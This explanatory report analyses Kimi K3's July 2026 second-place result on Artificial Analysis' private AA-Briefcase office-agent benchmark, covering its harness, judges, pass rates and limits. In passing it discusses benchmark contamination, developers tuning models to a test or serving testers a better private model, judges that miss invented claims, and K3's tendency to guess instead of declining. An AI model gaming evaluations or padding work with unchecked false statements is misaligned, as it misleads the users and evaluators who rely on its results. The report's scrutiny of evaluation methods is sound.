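# Kimi K3 on the AA-Briefcase test of office work by AI agents

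## What was reported about Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3 is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in mid-July 2026. On 21 July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model had come second on AA-Briefcase, the firm's private test of long office projects, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic. The test has 91 tasks across four simulated projects, and each task calls for finished work such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or memo.

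K3 was also expensive and slow, averaging $10.57 and 56.4 minutes per task. It cost more per task than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored almost 200 Elo points lower. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate.

| Figure from 21 July 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase Elo, Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1574 |
| AA-Briefcase Elo, Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1543 |
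| AA-Briefcase Elo, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1501 |
| AA-Briefcase Elo, Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 1388 |
| AA-Briefcase Elo, Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1347 |
| Average cost per task, Kimi K3 | $10.57 |
| Average time per task, Kimi K3 | 56.4 minutes |

The AA-Briefcase Elo combines how often a model's work is correct, how good the analysis is and how professional the result looks, so two models can have similar scores but different strengths.

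### How a language model does office work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens that K3 read (input) and $15 per million tokens it wrote (output). The cost per task on AA-Briefcase is what a model's tokens would cost at such prices.

To do office work, a model has to run as an agent, working in steps called turns until it submits its work. In each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and replies, usually with a request to use a tool, for instance to open an email archive, run a calculation or write a file. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the next turn begins. K3 averaged 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Claude Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

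The conversation grows with every turn, but it must fit within the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process in a single request. K3's window holds a million tokens, or about 1,573 A4 pages of 12-point type according to *Kimi K3*, Artificial Analysis' reference page for the model.

Models such as K3 write out reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning as output. An effort setting controls how much reasoning the model writes. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 launched with only the max setting, and low and high would follow in later updates. The July figures therefore describe K3 at max effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also ran at max, so the setting gave K3 no advantage over them. The figures don't show how much quality a user would lose, or how much money and time the user would save, by running K3 at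 a lower setting.

Language models also grade other models' work. A model that does this is called a judge model, and a rating like K3's depends on the judge's judgments as well as on the work itself.

### Moonshot AI and Artificial Analysis

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, in March 2023. Yang, who runs the company, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Moonshot's backers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Its chatbot and its models are both called Kimi. The first Kimi model was closed, meaning Moonshot kept it on its own servers. According to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, the model attracted so little interest that the company decided to let outsiders download its later ones. K3's immediate predecessor, Kimi K2.6, came out in April 2026.

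Artificial Analysis, based in San Francisco, describes itself as an independent benchmarking company. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started the company in 2023, after Hill-Smith had trouble choosing a model for a legal assistant he was building, and opened it to the public in 2024. According to the company profile in AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*, it also sells advice and custom benchmarking to organisations adopting AI and to technology providers. It therefore does business with the industry whose products it ranks. The AA-Briefcase score still carries more weight than a developer's own figure would, because Artificial Analysis was not selling the model it tested. However, it keeps the tasks, input files and marking criteria private, so nobody outside the firm can repeat the measurement.

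### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to store what a model learns. Kimi K2.6 had one trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese model that outsiders can download, has 1.6 trillion. K3 uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, because its mixture-of-experts design divides most of the network into 896 blocks and sends each token through 16 of them. Moonshot did not disclose at launch how many parameters are active for each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave an estimate of 50 billion. Moonshot later disclosed the actual figure, 104 billion, in the model's official description, *Kimi K3*. K3 therefore takes more computation to run than early readers had reason to think.

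Kimi K3 accepts text and images and replies in text. Image input is useful for office work because it lets an agent check the slides it has made.

On 16 July customers could get K3 only from Moonshot, through the Kimi website, the company's desktop and coding applications, and its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. K3's list price was $15 per million tokens of output, well below the $50 for Claude Fable 5 that Fortune (2026) cited in its report on the market reaction, but far above the $4 for Kimi K2.6. In October, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stressed that K3 was not launched as a discount substitute, unlike R1, the Chinese model that had unsettled markets in January 2025.

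Moonshot conceded in its launch post that K3's overall performance trailed both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Briefcase, K3 did slightly better than this assessment suggested, finishing 42 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The weights and their licence

In the launch post, the developer also promised to release the full model weights, which are the trained parameters, by 27 July. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without going through the developer. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, said that an open-weight release can leave a model's data and development history opaque, whereas an open-source release should let outsiders study how the system was developed.

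Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights*, confirmed that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as scheduled. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the download is 1.56 terabytes. The new Kimi K3 License lets companies use the model internally, or build it into products for end users, without paying. A business that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Interconnected called that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently describing the model as open weight rather than open source.

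Artificial Analysis published its AA-Briefcase figures on 17 and 21 July, before anyone outside Moonshot could run K3 on other machines. The 56.4 minutes therefore depend partly on Moonshot's servers, as well as on the number of turns and the amount of text K3 wrote. Other suppliers quickly began offering K3 once the weights were out. On 27 July Willison counted seven on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and most charged the same as Moonshot.

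### The order of events

AA-Briefcase was a month old when K3 arrived. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), published on 18 June, ranked Claude Fable 5 first, Claude Opus 4.8 second and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, third. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after that, about a week before K3, so second place in July was against a different set of models than in June.

Accounts of K3's release differ by a day because of time zones. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) reported the launch on the evening of 16 July in the eastern United States. It was already the morning of Friday 17 July in Beijing, and Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) and Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026) give that date.

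Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first AA-Briefcase figure for K3 on 17 July, in a general review of the model. The score of 1547 already placed K3 second, behind Claude Fable 5. Most of the review concerned the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, on which K3 came third. On the Index, K3 was cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8, at an average of $0.94 per task compared with $1.80.

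Demand soon outran Moonshot's computing capacity. Three days after the Asian launch date the company stopped accepting new subscriptions, as Krywko reported.

Artificial Analysis published its article devoted to AA-Briefcase on 21 July, which reversed the impression about cost. The firm noted directly under the headline that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and averaged nearly an hour per task. The Japanese news site Gigazine covered the result on 23 July. Although the result was good, Gigazine led with the cost and the time per task, following Artificial Analysis's own emphasis.

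K3's rating had meanwhile fallen from 1547 to 1543. By 23 July it was 1548, and Claude Fable 5's was 1583, according to scores that Moonshot AI copied from Artificial Analysis into K3's official description. Ratings of this type change whenever the tester adds models and recalculates, which is probably all that happened here. The order of the leading models stayed the same, and five points is small compared with the 42-point gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 July.

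Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. By early December 2026, K3 had dropped out of the top fifteen on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, and K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth. The July result is therefore evidence about one model at one moment, and the rank is less interesting than what K3 had to be able to do to earn it.

Hours after the launch, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 performed in real work. Artificial Analysis had built AA-Briefcase to resemble real work more closely than most benchmarks, with long projects, disordered files and deliverables a manager might request. K3 ranked second on it, but each task cost more than ten dollars and took nearly an hour. What does that result show about K3's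 ability to do office work?

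## How the AA-Briefcase test works

AA-Briefcase puts a model in roughly the position of a new employee who joins a project partway through and has to work out from the company's files what is going on. Artificial Analysis built four such projects, which it calls scenarios, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each scenario runs over several simulated weeks with two to five tasks a week, for a total of 91 tasks across the four.

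### The files, the authors and the finished work

The four scenarios contain nearly 2,000 source files. These include exports from email and the workplace chat program Slack, which hold more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 messages. The rest are like the files on a company's shared drive, such as spreadsheets, interview transcripts, market research, standards documents and board papers. Some of this material is real, some was adapted by Artificial Analysis from real material, and some is invented.

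An agent may have to search hundreds of files for a single task, and some of the files contradict one another, as they do in a real company. If a spreadsheet gives one sales figure and a later email corrects it, the agent has to find both and decide which to use. The request can also leave out requirements that appear only in the source files. For example, a manager might ask for a board presentation after mentioning in a chat thread, weeks earlier, that the board wants no more than ten slides. An agent that followed only the written request would miss that limit.

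On AA-Briefcase, the model has to find the right document as part of the task. Many tests of document work are easier in this respect. For example, in GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test that Artificial Analysis also runs, the model receives the complete text of the document with the question.

Specialists in data science, product management and corporate strategy developed the tasks over several months. They came from companies including Google and the consultancies McKinsey & Company and Boston Consulting Group. The founders of Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, have similar backgrounds. The firm says Hill-Smith used to work for McKinsey and Cameron worked in strategy consulting. AA-Briefcase therefore reflects what consultants and product teams at large companies regard as good work. A high score is weaker evidence of skill at other work, such as drafting contracts, for which the firm runs a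 separate legal test.

The files that the agent must hand in include spreadsheets, slide decks, memos, financial models and design mock-ups. In its July article on K3, Artificial Analysis mentioned "UI mock-ups", which are drafts of how an app or program's screens would look. Gigazine's report described these as websites, but a mock-up only has to show a design, not work as a website. Artificial Analysis breaks down results by file type into Excel, PowerPoint, PDF, Word and "Other".

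### A run from start to finish

Artificial Analysis runs every model on AA-Briefcase in Stirrup, its own harness (the software that runs a model as an agent). *Stirrup* (2025) says that the firm studied leading agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and that the harness lets the model decide how to approach a task, whereas many other frameworks impose a fixed sequence of steps. Using one harness makes the comparison between models fairer, but K3 may do better or worse in Moonshot's own applications than it does in Stirrup.

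Artificial Analysis describes the procedure and gives the full instructions to the agent in its methodology. The current version, v1.1, differs from the July version only in how the firm calculates ratings, so the procedure for K3 was the same.

A run begins with one long message that describes the working environment, the scenario, the current week and the task, and ends with the exact names of the files to hand in. The environment is a sandbox, an isolated Linux computer. One folder holds reference material for the whole scenario, and another holds the documents for that week. The agent can read both folders but cannot change them, so it has to copy a file before editing it.

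The sandbox has no internet connection, so the agent can't look up a fact, install a program or search for somebody else's solution. Most of the software it might need is already installed: the programming language Python with the usual packages for data analysis, the office suite LibreOffice, and tools for reading scanned pages and producing PDFs. Being offline makes the test more controlled, because all models work from the same evidence, but also less realistic, because an analyst in an office would probably check a doubtful market figure online.

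The agent does nearly everything with a single tool that runs commands and code. It uses this tool to search the email export, open a spreadsheet, calculate a forecast or build a slide deck. Each command starts afresh, so if the agent changes folders in one command, the next command starts in the original folder again. The sandbox stops any command that runs longer than 20 minutes.

Models that accept images, including K3, also get an image viewer for checking their work. At the launch in June, Claude Fable 5 used the viewer about 21 times per task, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used it about once every ten tasks and often submitted files it had never looked at.

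The agent may take up to 500 turns. K3 averaged 83, so the limit is unlikely to have cut much of its work short. A long run can also fill the model's context window. When the window is nearly full, Stirrup summarises the earlier conversation, according to the software's documentation, Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup*. The conversation loses any detail that the summary omits, although the agent can reopen the original file.

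The agent can end the run with either of two other tools. The first submits its work. The agent provides a short summary and the location of each deliverable, and the software checks that there is an actual file at each location. Only work submitted this way counts. The second tool lets the agent give up, and it must state a reason. Under the instructions, the agent may give up only if the task is truly impossible, for example because a necessary input is missing, and not because it is difficult.

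The agent cannot ask anyone questions during the run. If the request is ambiguous, it has to choose an interpretation and note its assumptions in the summary. This is harsher than most offices, where a short message to a colleague would settle the matter. The test probably penalises a cautious model that would have asked, and it gives no credit for knowing when to ask.

Each scenario is what Artificial Analysis calls a multi-week project, though the weeks pass only in the story. The agent does each task in a separate run and doesn't see what it submitted for earlier ones. When a task builds on earlier work, the firm can give every model the same base files. For example, if a task in week four uses a forecast from week two, the agent gets a reference forecast to work from, even if its own was wrong.

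This keeps one early mistake from affecting the rest of the scenario, which is sensible if the aim is to compare models task by task. However, it removes one of the hardest parts of a long project, which is working with the results of your own earlier decisions and noticing when they were bad. K3's result shows that it could do many separate jobs of just under an hour on average, but not that it could complete a six-week project by itself.

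The agent also attempts each task only once. Artificial Analysis repeats most of the other tests in its Intelligence Index three or five times. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, Hill-Smith warned that results can vary enormously when a test has few questions and a model takes it only once. With 91 tasks, good and bad luck should partly cancel out in the overall score. But a single attempt can't show how often K3 would succeed if a user gave it the same task repeatedly.

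### An example: the market for eggs

The scored tasks are private, but Artificial Analysis has published a fifth scenario, AA-Briefcase Lite, as an example on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Results on it don't count towards a model's score. The scenario concerns due diligence, the investigation a buyer or investor makes before putting money into a company.

One of its tasks is to write an overview of the New Zealand market for shell eggs, which are eggs sold whole rather than as liquid or powder. The sample submission consists of market_overview.tex, which is the report's source text in the typesetting language LaTeX, and market_overview.pdf, which is produced from it.

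The sandbox is offline, so facts about the egg market have to come from the supplied files or the model's training. A careful agent would first list the files in both folders and search them for market data. It would then compare any figures that disagree, write the LaTeX text and compile it into a PDF. Finally, it could convert the pages to images to check for tables that run off the page, and fix them before submitting.

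A judge model then marks the submission against a list of pass-or-fail checks. For example, one check might require the overview to state the market's annual value and name a source for it. A submission with the right value but no source fails this check, because the judge may not give partial credit. The judge receives only the task, the check and the submitted files, so a source named only in the agent's closing summary does not count.

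Artificial Analysis designed the test to catch work that looks polished but is wrong. For example, a report may have clean headings and a neat chart but take its market value from a file that a later document corrected. The test uses side-by-side comparisons to judge the quality of the analysis and the presentation, so this report could fail the check on market value and still beat another model's report on presentation.

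The kind of failure also depends on how capable the model is. At the launch, weaker models most often failed by overlooking relevant files or by submitting something unusable or nothing. Stronger models usually produced a usable report but missed some of the requirements, including those hidden in the source files. Both groups often produced faulty or unfinished analysis.

### Why the tasks are private

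Developers train models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test and its answers are online, they may end up in the training data, and a model can then score well because it was trained on the answers. This is called contamination. The news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives it as one possible reason why leading models got near-perfect scores on several public tests. GPT-5.2, for example, scored almost 97 percent on a set of competition problems from 2025.

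*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is mainly about the risks of leaving evaluation to private companies, but it also lists advantages of private test sets, including lower contamination and the difficulty of tuning a model to questions that outsiders cannot see. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase to its Intelligence Index in September, it doubled the weight of private material to 40 percent of the index. It said it did this to prevent gaming.

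The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the firm about the checks, the most important part of the test. They can read the instructions to the agents and the judges, download Stirrup and study the egg example, but they can't find out whether a check is unfair or mistaken. In the same September update, Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer keys of another of its tests, which measures reasoning over long documents. Only the firm and those it gives access to can find any similar errors in the AA-Briefcase checks.

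Private tasks aren't completely secret, either. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send it the task and the contents of any files the model opens. K3 ran on Moonshot's servers in July, so they processed this material. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) takes the strict position that a test has leaked as soon as someone sends it to a model in this way.

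Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in August that outside testers had long relied on contracts and on agreements that the developer keeps no logs of their prompts to reduce this risk, and it discussed adding technical and cryptographic protection. Artificial Analysis describes no such measures in its AA-Briefcase methodology. It may have unpublished agreements, but readers have no basis for assuming so.

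The firm doesn't show the checks to the model under test, but it has to show them to the judge models. The current judges for pass-or-fail checks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If any developer could learn the marking criteria this way, it would be one of Moonshot's American competitors rather than Moonshot itself.

Leakage is a poor explanation for K3's result in July. The test had been public for only four weeks when Moonshot released the model, and the material sent to a model under test doesn't include the marking criteria. Leakage is a more serious concern for later models, whose developers have had months to learn from any earlier runs they kept.

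Keeping the questions secret also doesn't solve a subtler problem that Hill-Smith raised with Latent Space. Once a test becomes prominent, developers work on whatever it measures, and scores can rise faster than general ability even if no one has seen the questions. A developer could train a model on thousands of office projects that it wrote to resemble the egg example. Some of that training would also help real users, but the score would probably improve more than the users' work. Hill-Smith saw no remedy except to keep building new tests.

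### How independent Artificial Analysis is

Nobody else can repeat the measurement, so its credibility depends partly on who pays Artificial Analysis. The firm has customers in the AI industry, but its founders told Latent Space that no company pays to appear on the public website. It isn't clear from their account whether Moonshot or any of its rivals is a customer.

They also described a precaution against cheating by developers. A developer sometimes gives the firm private access to a model that could be better than the one the public gets. Artificial Analysis therefore repeats its tests through accounts that don't carry its name. Hill-Smith said developers accept this because each wants to be sure the others can't manipulate the results. That reason is fairly convincing. The release of K3's weights added another safeguard, since anyone could now compare the downloaded model with the one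 on Moonshot's servers.

The firm has eight named backers, all individuals. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross run AI Grant, the startup programme that brought the founders to San Francisco. The others are Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Charlie Songhurst and Shawn Wang. D'Angelo has served on the board of OpenAI, and Delangue heads Hugging Face. Wang, known as swyx, hosts the Latent Space podcast, where the founders gave their fullest account of their independence. He asked them directly how they made money, but as an investor he had a stake in the firm.

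None of this points to a bias in favour of K3. If the tie to OpenAI had influenced the ranking, it would probably have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished behind K3. Some of the task authors came from Google, but Google's models did worse on AA-Briefcase at launch than expected from their general results.

Artificial Analysis has since worked more closely with a developer. In the headline paragraph of its *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a test that DeepMind had created. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 percent. The founders had said in the interview that they were comfortable with such partnerships as long as they disclosed them. Google's second place on this test is better evidence of the firm's independence than that promise.

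### The missing human score

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI at work, praised AA-Briefcase when it came out and asked where the human score was. Artificial Analysis gives no human score in its launch article or its current methodology, and the leading entries on the leaderboard in early December were all AI models.

Two days before it launched AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of GDPval-AA, another test of office work, in which a rating of 1000 stood for human performance. On AA-Briefcase, a rating of 1000 now stands for the performance of GPT-5.5 at medium effort. K3's rating of 1543 in July therefore measured it against other models, not against a competent analyst.

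A human score might have changed how the result looked, as a study by the AI company Mercor illustrates. According to *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting test, and they scored about 37 percent on average. On the four tasks Barton plotted, their accuracy ranged from zero to about 90 percent, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts at those four tasks and took less than ten minutes each time.

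People can therefore do much worse on such tests than one might expect, and a model that scores well below 100 percent may still outperform them. But the 37 percent figure should not be applied to AA-Briefcase, because Mercor's tasks were well defined and of medium length, whereas much of the difficulty of AA-Briefcase comes from unclear requirements and disordered files. People used to office politics and half-finished email threads might do relatively better on it.

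Measuring human performance on AA-Briefcase would be expensive. Professionals would have to read up on four companies and produce up to 91 pieces of work, and the results would depend on whether the firm hired recent graduates or experienced consultants. Even a sample of ten or fifteen tasks would help. Without any human results, a buyer can see from AA-Briefcase that K3 did better than Claude Opus 4.8, but not whether either model did the work as well as the person who does it now.

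## Evidence from pass-or-fail checks

Kimi K3 passed 51 percent of the pass-or-fail checks on AA-Briefcase in July 2026, more than any other model except Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis calls this share the rubric pass rate, where a rubric is the list of checks for a task. The other two parts of the headline score are based on comparisons between models' work, so a model can score well on them with poor work if its rivals' work is worse. The checks are closer to an absolute standard because each one tests the deliverable against a set requirement.

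### How a judge marks a check

The judge model receives only the task, the check and the submitted files. It returns a pass or a fail with a short explanation that points to evidence in the submission. Under the grading instructions in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a deliverable fails the check if any required element is missing, materially wrong or unsupported. The judge also may not treat a file's name as evidence of what the file contains.

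The judges are Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each check is assigned to one judge, which marks it for every model. If GPT-5.5 is strict about what counts as a clear recommendation, it is strict with both K3 and Fable 5. But a judge that misinterprets a check may do so for every model, and the other two judges can't correct the error because they don't mark that check.

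All three judges were already available when the test launched in June, so they probably marked K3's work in July. All three also ranked below K3 on the test, but this matters less than it might because the check can give them the answer. Seeing whether a memo contains a particular figure is much easier than working the figure out from hundreds of files.

A more practical weakness is that the judge sees a converted version of each file instead of opening it as a colleague would. It receives text, images and a note in place of anything the software can't convert, so work lost in the conversion can't earn a pass. The testing company Vals AI describes this problem in *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, its legal benchmark. Some checks depended on tracked changes in Word files, but the judges couldn't see the inserted and deleted text until Vals AI fixed a bug in how the software read the files. There is no sign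 of the same bug in AA-Briefcase, but its tasks also call for Word files, spreadsheets and slide decks, which are hard to convert without losing anything.

### Which errors the checks catch

Without the source files, the judge can catch an error only if the authors of the checks anticipated it.

Suppose a bank manager asks for a memo on whether to close a call centre, and the rubric has four checks. The memo must put the annual saving at $2.4 million, recommend waiting until the lease ends, mention the notice period for staff, and name a source for the saving. An agent's memo gives the right saving and recommendation and cites a finance spreadsheet, but it misses the notice period, which appears only in an email. It also includes an invented claim that customer complaints fell by 30 percent last year.

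The memo passes three of the four checks. It fails the fourth because it omits the notice period. It would also have failed a check if it had given the wrong saving or recommended closing the centre at once. The invented fall in complaints doesn't lower the score, because no check mentions complaints. The reference to the spreadsheet passes even if the spreadsheet doesn't contain the cited figure, because the grading instructions tell the judge to check only whether a citation is "present, specific, and well-formed in the submission".

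That instruction is reasonable for a judge that can't open the sources and might otherwise fail accurate citations it couldn't confirm. But it means that a high pass rate is evidence that the required content is present, and much weaker evidence that the rest of the document is true. There is also an incentive to write more, because extra text may satisfy a check, and any false statements in it lower the pass rate only if they conflict with a check.

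Pass-or-fail marking can miss serious false statements, as Artificial Analysis' own legal test shows. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, supplied the tasks, and the current version also compares every deliverable with the source documents to find false statements. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed 96.0 percent of the criteria, the highest share among the fifteen leading entries, but averaged 1.68 false or unsupported statements per task that were serious enough to mislead a reader on a substantive point. GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort passed 92.5 percent of the criteria and averaged 0.03 such statements per task.

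Artificial Analysis added this comparison after Harvey's studies found that such errors strongly influenced which documents lawyers preferred. The legal test now scores a task zero if the work contains even one serious false statement, while AA-Briefcase has no such rule.

K3 is not among those fifteen entries, so its rate of false statements in long documents remains unknown. Its results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall without any files, give some reason for concern. Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered 46 percent of the questions correctly, up from 33 percent for Kimi K2.6. But when K3 didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 51 percent of the time (its hallucination rate), up from 39 percent for K2.6. An agent with the right spreadsheet open has less need to guess, so this rate is a poor guide to how many false statements K3 makes in office work.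 Still, it is a reason not to assume that the unchecked half of a K3 report is as reliable as the checked half.

### The pass rates in July

Artificial Analysis published these pass rates for four models in its article of 21 July. The combined scores are from the same day.

| Model | Checks passed | AA-Briefcase Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 1574 |
| Kimi K3 | 51% | 1543 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 1388 |
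| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% | 1501 |

K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is much larger on the checks than on the combined score. Its 42-point Elo lead on the combined score corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56 percent. On the checks, its pass rate was more than nine percentage points higher, and it passed about 22 percent more checks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol made up much of the difference with its presentation. It passed slightly fewer checks than Claude Sonnet 5 but finished 113 points ahead overall. Before K3's release, Artificial Analysis had attributed Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol largely to the checks (*GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026). For users who care more about correct figures than attractive slides, K3 was therefore a clearer second in July than its headline score suggests.

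Each model attempted each of the 91 tasks only once, so these rates have a margin of error, which the July article doesn't give. If a model's pass rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess, its average over 91 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√91, or about 2.6 points. The difference between two models would have a standard error of about 3.7 points if their results were independent.

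On that assumption, K3's five-point deficit to Fable 5 could easily be due to chance, while its nine-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol probably isn't. The real uncertainty is likely somewhat smaller, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and this shared variation cancels out when both do the same tasks.

Three days after the article on K3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place on AA-Briefcase with a pass rate above Fable 5's 56 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the gain mainly to the higher pass rate and better analysis, but doesn't give the rate itself.

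### What 51 percent means for a user

K3's pass rate of 51 percent could mean that it did half of its tasks perfectly and the rest not at all, or that it met about half of the requirements on every task. A user would much prefer the first pattern, at least if the good files were easy to tell from the bad ones. The launch results suggest that K3's work was closer to the second.

Artificial Analysis reported that in June, Fable 5 had the highest pass rate but passed every check on only 3 percent of tasks (about three of 91). On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks.

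Passing every check is hard because the chances multiply. If a task had ten checks and a model had a 51 percent chance of passing each one independently, it would pass all ten about once in 840 attempts. Real checks aren't independent, since whether an agent finds the right spreadsheet may determine whether it passes or fails four of them. Complete successes are therefore more common than this calculation implies, though still rare.

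A model can pass a very high share of the criteria but fully complete few tasks. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports both measures for the first version of the legal test. Fable 5 passed 93.6 percent of the criteria but met all of them on only 14.2 percent of tasks, and 13 of the 28 models tested did not fully complete any task.

Neither Artificial Analysis's July article nor the text of the current leaderboard gives K3's share of fully completed tasks. Since K3 passed fewer checks than Fable 5, its share was probably also in the low single digits. K3 could still have fully completed more tasks than Fable 5 if the checks it passed were concentrated in fewer tasks, but with an average pass rate of 51 percent, it is very unlikely to have completed a large share of them.

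On the Vals AI benchmark of legal work, K3 met every criterion on 12.92 percent of tasks as of November 2026, compared with 27.08 percent for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Vals AI used a different harness and different judges from Artificial Analysis, so its results can't be combined with those of the other legal test. They also can't be carried over to AA-Briefcase. The leading models pass about 95 percent of the criteria on the Vals AI benchmark, so they are far closer to complete success on a typical task than K3 was in July. The Vals AI results do show that K3 can sometimes produce a long professional document that meets a whole list of requirements, but usually doesn't.

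Meeting every requirement is a harsh standard for office work, since a manager may accept a market report that lacks one minor figure. The pass rate also doesn't show how much each failed check matters. A deck with one slide too many may fail the same number of checks as a deck with the wrong profit forecast. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test that Artificial Analysis also runs, separates "blocking" criteria from the rest and gives a score of zero to any program that fails one. Artificial Analysis describes no such distinction for AA-Briefcase.

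Some of the checks may also be faulty. Vals AI notes that Harvey removed 17 criteria from its private legal tasks because no one could have satisfied them, and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. One impossible criterion stops every model from completing a task, so if AA-Briefcase also contains a few, some of its 31 hardest tasks look harder than they are. But a few faulty checks can't explain why the best model completed only three tasks.

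The 31 difficult tasks also affect how to interpret K3's average. If K3 passed 30 percent of the checks on those tasks, it would need to pass about 62 percent on the other 60 to reach 51 percent overall. The 30 and 62 percent figures are hypothetical, but K3 could well do better than its average on routine requests and much worse on difficult ones.

The published results don't show whether K3 is better at spreadsheets than at slide decks, for example. Artificial Analysis gave no results by file type in its July article. Its current leaderboard charts pass rates by file type, with colours running from red for the lowest score on each type to green for the highest. The colours help users compare models on spreadsheets, but they don't show how often K3's spreadsheets are right, and the firm has published no written figures by file type for K3.

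For most users, then, K3's work in July was a draft. Whether a draft that meets half of the requirements saves time depends on how quickly someone can find the requirements it missed. A missing chart is obvious, but finding a figure from an outdated spreadsheet requires an expert and the original files, and checking for it may take nearly as long as doing the analysis.

### Checks that need several files

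For each check, the firm identified the smallest set of source files that an agent must read to pass. Some checks need none, because the task and its accompanying background contain everything necessary, while others need five or more.

Artificial Analysis sorted the models in its June sample into three tiers by overall pass rate: at least 30 percent, from 15 to 30 percent, and below 15 percent. Pass rates in all three tiers fell as checks needed more source files. The top tier's rate fell from about 55 percent on checks that needed no source files to about 40 percent on those that needed at least five, and the weaker models' rates fell more.

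Even with no files to find, the strongest models failed about 45 percent of the checks, so much of the difficulty must lie in something other than searching, such as following all the instructions or doing the analysis correctly. The drop of 15 points on checks that draw on five files may also be partly because those checks require longer calculations or more judgment about conflicting evidence.

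K3 was not in this sample. Its pass rate of 51 percent would have put it in the top tier, which included every model from 30 percent upwards. K3 probably also did worse on checks that needed many files, since this happened in every tier, but the published results don't show how much worse. It could have reached its average by doing very well on simple checks and badly on complicated ones, or by doing moderately well on both. The difference matters to anyone planning to give K3 a folder with hundreds of documents.

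### How strong and weak models failed

The launch article contrasts weak models, which often handed in nothing usable, with strong ones, which missed requirements. This contrast is based on shares of each tier's own failures, which Artificial Analysis scaled to add up to 100 percent, so it doesn't show that strong models missed more requirements than weak ones. For example, if a weak model fails 90 checks, 30 of them because it missed a requirement, missed requirements make up a third of its failures. If a strong model fails 45 checks, 25 of them for the same reason, they make up more than half of its failures, even though it missed fewer requirements.

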